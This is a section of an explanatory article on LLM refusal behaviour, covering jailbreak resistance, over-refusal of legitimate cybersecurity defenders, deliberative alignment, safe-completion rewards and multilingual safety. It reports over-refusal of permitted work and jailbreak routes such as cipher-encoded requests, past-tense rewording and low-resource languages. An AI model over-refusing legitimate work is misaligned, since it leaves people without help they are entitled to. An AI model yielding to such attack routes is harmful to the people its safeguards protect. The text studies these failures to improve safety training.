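| Gemma-4-31B | 3.2% | 7.5% | 13.2% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% | 12.2% | 5.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 25.1% | 29.6% | 8.7% |

GPT-OSS-20B refused 32% to 45% of the prompts labeled harmless in two sets, even without a jailbreak text. Human reviewers disputed about a third of those labels, so some of the refusals may have been right. But Gemma refused only 3% to 8% of those in the same two sets, so the disputed labels alone can't explain GPT-OSS's rate.

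Qwen3.5 had the best results on direct requests, with almost no harmful answers and few needless refusals. When requests came inside a jailbreak text, it gave harmful answers to less than 0.1% of the harmful ones, but it also refused nearly a third of the harmless ones. It seems to refuse partly because of the jailbreak text itself. This is sensible, since few people put an innocent question inside a jailbreak, but it means that part of the model's resistance comes from recognizing a familiar form. It is unclear whether the model would resist an unfamiliar form equally well.

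The two Apertus models in the table showed the opposite effect. When requests were placed inside a jailbreak text, these models refused fewer harmless requests and gave harmful answers to between 25% and 32% of harmful ones, so the text made them less likely to refuse either kind.

### Refusing the defenders

Researchers or models wrote all of those harmless prompts. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 2,390 real requests from a US student competition in which teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but defenders have to use the same vocabulary as attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, refused or gave evasive answers to 12.2% of the requests overall.

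Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for the rest. The two groups are different requests that students happened to write, not matched pairs, although Campbell and colleagues describe them as equivalent in meaning. Students may have used those words mostly for tasks that models refuse anyway. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none of those about reading system logs.

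Alarming words also account for few of the refusals. Based on the reported percentages, only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained any of the listed words, and those requests led to around 37 of the 291 refusals.

That fits the team's results when they tried to predict which requests a model would refuse. They measured success by the chance that the predictor would rank a refused request above an answered one, where guessing gives 50%. A predictor based only on whether a request contained alarming words or a claim of permission reached 57%, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole request reached 83%. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models react to how close a request is in meaning to harmful content. They didn't measure that closeness directly, but the result rules out the models simply checking for a list of forbidden words.

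The models also refused more often when students said they had permission or were on the defending team (21.8% compared with 11.6%). When the researchers removed these statements from the requests, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Because the tasks stayed the same, this is better evidence about wording than the vocabulary comparison. The models may have learned to associate such explanations with lying, and without a way to check a user's role, they can't distinguish a defender from an attacker who makes the same claim.

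These models therefore seem to refuse based on a request's topic and familiar signs of an attack, more than on what the person is trying to do. Adding harmful prompts about hacking would probably strengthen the association between topic and refusal. Adding legitimate requests from people who work with dangerous subjects would weaken it, and the competition's transcripts are a better source of such requests than any a researcher could invent.

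## Can written rules and reasoning stand in for missing examples?

Requests from real defenders could teach a model more about hacking, but little about copyright or about handling requests in languages missing from the training data. Some developers therefore train models on the rules themselves. A model that knows a rule and can reason about it might work out what a user wants, even when the language or phrasing is unfamiliar, and check the request against the rule. If that worked reliably, gaps in the prompt data would matter much less.

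### Deliberative alignment

The best-known attempt is OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the method behind the company's o-series of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI argues that ordinary refusal training forces a model to reconstruct the rules from labelled examples. This takes a lot of data and leaves the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests badly drawn. The alternative has five steps:

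1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. They give it prompts already sorted by harm category, together with the written policy for that category, and record its reasoning and answers.
3. A second model, which can read the policy, scores the results, and the developers discard the poor ones.
4. They delete the policy from the prompts and use SFT to train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without it.
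5. In reinforcement learning, the policy-reading model scores new answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more frequent.

The policy is missing in step 4, so the model can reproduce the reasoning only by learning what the policy contains. Nobody has to write answers by hand, but the process still starts from a collection of harmful prompts.

In OpenAI's main example, the o1 model decodes a request written in a simple cipher, recalls the policy on helping with crime and refuses. GPT-4 had failed on encoded requests in 2023. OpenAI also reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless prompts.

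The announcement claims "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios" (situations unlike those in training), but gives no figures for this and no results by language. The models it compares also differ in much more than their safety training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, points out that the tests used jailbreaks designed for models without such training, so new ones aimed at the chain of thought might work better. Simply rewording harmful requests in the past tense already got two early o-series models to answer most of them.

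### Attempts to copy the method

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried deliberative alignment on open models. They used seven reasoning models to teach six ordinary models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, whereas OpenAI's models learned from their own reasoning.

The students learned to reason about safety but still gave harmful answers, even after reinforcement learning. Many of these failures were unstable. When the team drew eight answers to each prompt, a student that had failed once often answered safely more than half the time. Its unsafe answers were also closer to what the original model would have produced, judging by the two models' internal activations. Training seems to have added new reasoning to the old behaviour more than it replaced that behaviour.

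Choosing whichever of the eight answers was least like the original model cut the attack success rate by 28% to 35% of its earlier value, depending on the test. Scores also fell by about 8% in mathematics and 11% in general knowledge, though Pathmanathan and Huang call the loss minimal.

Training a model on only a reasoning model's answers, without its reasoning, can make the trained model easier to jailbreak. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes training three open models on o1-mini's replies to about 28,000 XSafety prompts in several languages. This raised the share of successful attacks on MultiJail by up to 16.6 percentage points. Some XSafety prompts should not be refused, so part of the data may have taught the models to comply.

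It is also unclear how much the quality of the reasoning matters. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a comparison in which simple reasoning made models about as safe as more elaborate reasoning did. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) criticizes this kind of supervised fine-tuning for giving the text of a rule as much weight as the analysis of how it applies.

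### Does the reasoning decide anything?

The case for rules assumes that a model uses its chain of thought to reach a decision. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested this assumption on four open reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning.

A simple classifier trained on each model's activations at the start of its reasoning could often predict whether the model would refuse. Given one prompt that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered, the classifier told them apart 84% to 95% of the time. The first word of the reasoning barely predicted refusal, so the information was in the activations and not in the text.

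The team then cut the reasoning off after a fifth of its length and sampled eight final answers from that point. These answers usually agreed on whether to refuse. The reasoning sometimes switched between arguments for refusing and arguments for complying, but about 74% of these switches came when at least 95% of the final answers already agreed.

Turning reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where the outcome changed, no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more requests of both kinds and made the other three models answer more of both kinds. Existing methods for making models deliberate more mostly increased over-refusal.

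This is strong evidence against the idea that these models evaluate each request afresh. Training on rules may still be useful, because it may change how a model processes a prompt and so affect the decision before any reasoning appears. If it works that way, though, there is less reason to expect it to handle unfamiliar requests better than ordinary refusal training does. Reasoning may still be essential for a request in cipher, which the model has to decode before it can evaluate it, and averages over thousands of ordinary prompts would hide that.

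A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same prompts and answers, one with the reasoning and one without, and leave several languages out of both training sets. If reasoning can make up for missing examples, the copy trained with it should do better in those languages.

### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

OpenAI has since changed what it rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates why with two requests to o3 for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnics. The model answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the blunter one. It had apparently inferred the user's intent from the wording, although both answers would have been equally dangerous.

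Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. It starts with the same kind of SFT as deliberative alignment, but the model learns to choose among three responses: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, or a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each answer gets a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

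$$r = h \times s$$

Suppose a detailed harmful answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward, the product of the two, is 0. A bare refusal with scores of 0.1 and 1 earns 0.1, while a refusal that points to a safe alternative might earn 0.6. An answer that breaks the policy slightly, with scores of 0.9 and 0.5, earns 0.45, which is more than the bare refusal. Unless the model learns to offer good alternatives, it may therefore earn more by breaking the policy slightly than by refusing.

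OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing so that refusal depends on whether the answer would make the harm materially easier, rather than on whether the user seemed to want advice on doing something illegal. Users can now get an overview of how car thieves work, but not instructions. The model should still refuse a user who states an intention to cause harm.

To test the method, the team trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, changing only the type of safety training and keeping its amount, the architecture and the other data the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, although those two models differ in many other ways. People who had not seen OpenAI's policies rated the answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

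| Human rating | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Answer is the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, safe completions also reduced the share of clearly unsafe answers by a third. Before the human ratings, an automatic grader scored the models' answers to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. Safety improved on "dual-use" requests, which could serve a good or a bad purpose, and stayed about the same on benign and malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two versions were equally safe, but the one trained on safe completions was about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale.

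Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point, partly because the grading scale gives 1 to a bare refusal and 2 to an answer that adds safety information. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though the team thinks the extra failures were mostly minor. The reward's tolerance for slight violations could have contributed to the drop.

The controlled comparison supports the case that rules can make up for missing phrasings. People can word a dangerous request in countless ways, but a model that recognizes dangerous detail in its own answer doesn't need to have seen each wording. The experiment doesn't test missing categories, because OpenAI had written a policy for every category of prompt it used. The main results are broken down by intent and category rather than language, so they don't show whether rules can make up for missing languages.

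### Constitutions and synthetic prompts

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, also starts from written principles. A model answers harmful prompts, criticizes its answers against the principles and rewrites them, and developers train it on the rewritten versions. The model then uses the same principles to choose the better answer in each pair, and these choices replace human ones in training the preference model. OpenAI objects that Constitutional AI uses the principles only to generate labels, so the trained model never learns their text. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes OpenAI's method as "constitutional AI + chain of thought".

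The difference has since narrowed. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to write training data, including conversations in which the constitution might be relevant and material that helps the model learn the text.

Language models can use written rules to generate prompts as well as answers. For guard models that Anthropic described in early 2025, language models wrote prompts for each kind of permitted and forbidden content in a constitution, then translated them and reworded them in the style of known jailbreaks. A similar process could produce examples for all 1,680 of RefusEU's combinations of harm, style and language at little cost.

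Generating prompts from a constitution, a set of written rules, does not remove the need for data, but it moves much of the work from collecting prompts to writing rules and checking the generator's output. If the generator writes poor Hausa, its Hausa prompts will be poor, and a harm missing from the constitution will probably be missing from the prompts.

### Using what a model knows in English

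A model may have learned to refuse a request but do so only in English. *English as Defense Proxy* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by varying the languages of the prompt and the answer separately. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on MultiJail's three low-resource languages, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

| Prompt language | Answer language | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B |
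|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Local | 18.8% | 28.0% |
| English | Local | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| Local | English | 2.9% | 4.1% |

Answering in English made the models much safer, even when the harmful request was in the local language, so they must have understood many of these requests well enough to refuse them. However, the instruction to answer in English was also in English, which may have helped trigger refusals.

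Zhang and colleagues then built a training set without translating any harmful prompts. They took 50 English prompts from AdvBench, added an instruction to answer in a particular language, and paired each with a fixed refusal in that language. Doing this for ten languages gave 500 examples. The next table compares this method with SFT on translated prompts. The knowledge score is the percentage of correct answers on a multiple-choice test in five languages other than English.

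| Model and training | ASR, all languages | ASR, low-resource | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 10.9% | 25.1% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, translated prompts | 1.05% | 2.01% | 25.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, English prompts | 0.22% | 0.11% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B, none | 22.4% | 29.7% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B, translated prompts | 2.16% | 4.02% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B, English prompts | 0.92% | 0.95% | 30.6% |

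Both kinds of training nearly eliminated harmful answers, but training on translated prompts cut Llama's knowledge score by almost half. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model learning to refuse every prompt. Training on English prompts largely avoided it. But the knowledge test's multiple-choice questions seldom sound dangerous, and every training example ended in a refusal, so the model may still refuse harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

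The experiment shows that developers may not need translated harmful prompts. It doesn't show that a language can be left out of the training data, because the training set had refusals in all ten test languages. The experiment also didn't test English prompts with English refusals, although English-only pairs worked well for the smaller RefusEU model.

*LASA* similarly ties safety training to the layers where a model represents a text's meaning more than its language. This cut the average attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 24.7% to 2.8%.

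A small experiment supports translating the reasoning into other languages instead. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* describes a five-week project that extended STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety, to several languages. Training on the translated chains of thought worked better than training in English alone, often even on English tests.

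### What GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 show

GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B have ASRs below 1% across 60 languages, but these results don't settle whether rules can stand in for missing examples. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used deliberative alignment to teach the GPT-OSS models to refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks, but it also filtered some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data. The card doesn't break down the safety-training prompts by language, so multilingual examples could also explain GPT-OSS-20B's result.

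GPT-OSS-20B's low ASR is also partly due to the general caution that makes it over-refuse. Experiments by Ri and colleagues suggest that its reasoning adds to this caution.

The model does much worse on OpenAI's harder tests, which resemble real conversations with many turns. Graders judged 34% of its responses about non-violent crime unsafe, compared with under 2% on OpenAI's older test. In eight of the 11 categories, it still did better than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. This modestly supports deliberative alignment, since the two models differ in other ways.

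Qwen3.5-27B is a better example of a model refusing reliably in many languages, because it refused few harmless requests when they were direct. But its results don't show how Alibaba achieved this, since they would look the same whether it had trained the model on written rules, on prompts in dozens of languages or on both.

### Where missing data still matter

A rule covers only the harms its writers thought of. In both of OpenAI's methods, each safety prompt has a category with its own policy, so a harm outside the categories has no policy. For example, a model that followed Llama Guard 3's election category perfectly would still write manipulative messages that contain nothing false about how elections work.

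Rules should help most with subjects such as copyright, where a sentence can state an exception that a model would otherwise have to infer from many examples. They help less when the model lacks a fact needed to apply them, such as that *Passdeutsche* is a slur.

Reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse equally well in every language. Sarvam-30B reasons before it answers, yet it refused unevenly across the languages it was built for. Kompella and Mahajan found that the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts was nearly perpendicular to the one that produces a refusal, which helps explain how the model can detect harm without refusing.

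The problem seems worse in some African languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili with both literal translations and localized prompts. For most combinations of model and language, harmful prompts kept less than 10% of the refusal signal they had in English. The models represented the literal and localized versions almost identically, which the paper interprets as evidence that they encode the meaning but fail to act on it. The similarity alone doesn't establish this, because a model can also represent two prompts similarly when it understands neither.

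The language of the rules can also matter, as it did for one guard model tested with UbuntuGuard's translated policies. Developers can avoid this by keeping the rules in English, but they can't choose the language of the user's request. If a model can't identify a request in Twi as being about fraud, it can't apply a rule against fraud. In that case, more Twi text in pretraining would probably help more than a better rule.
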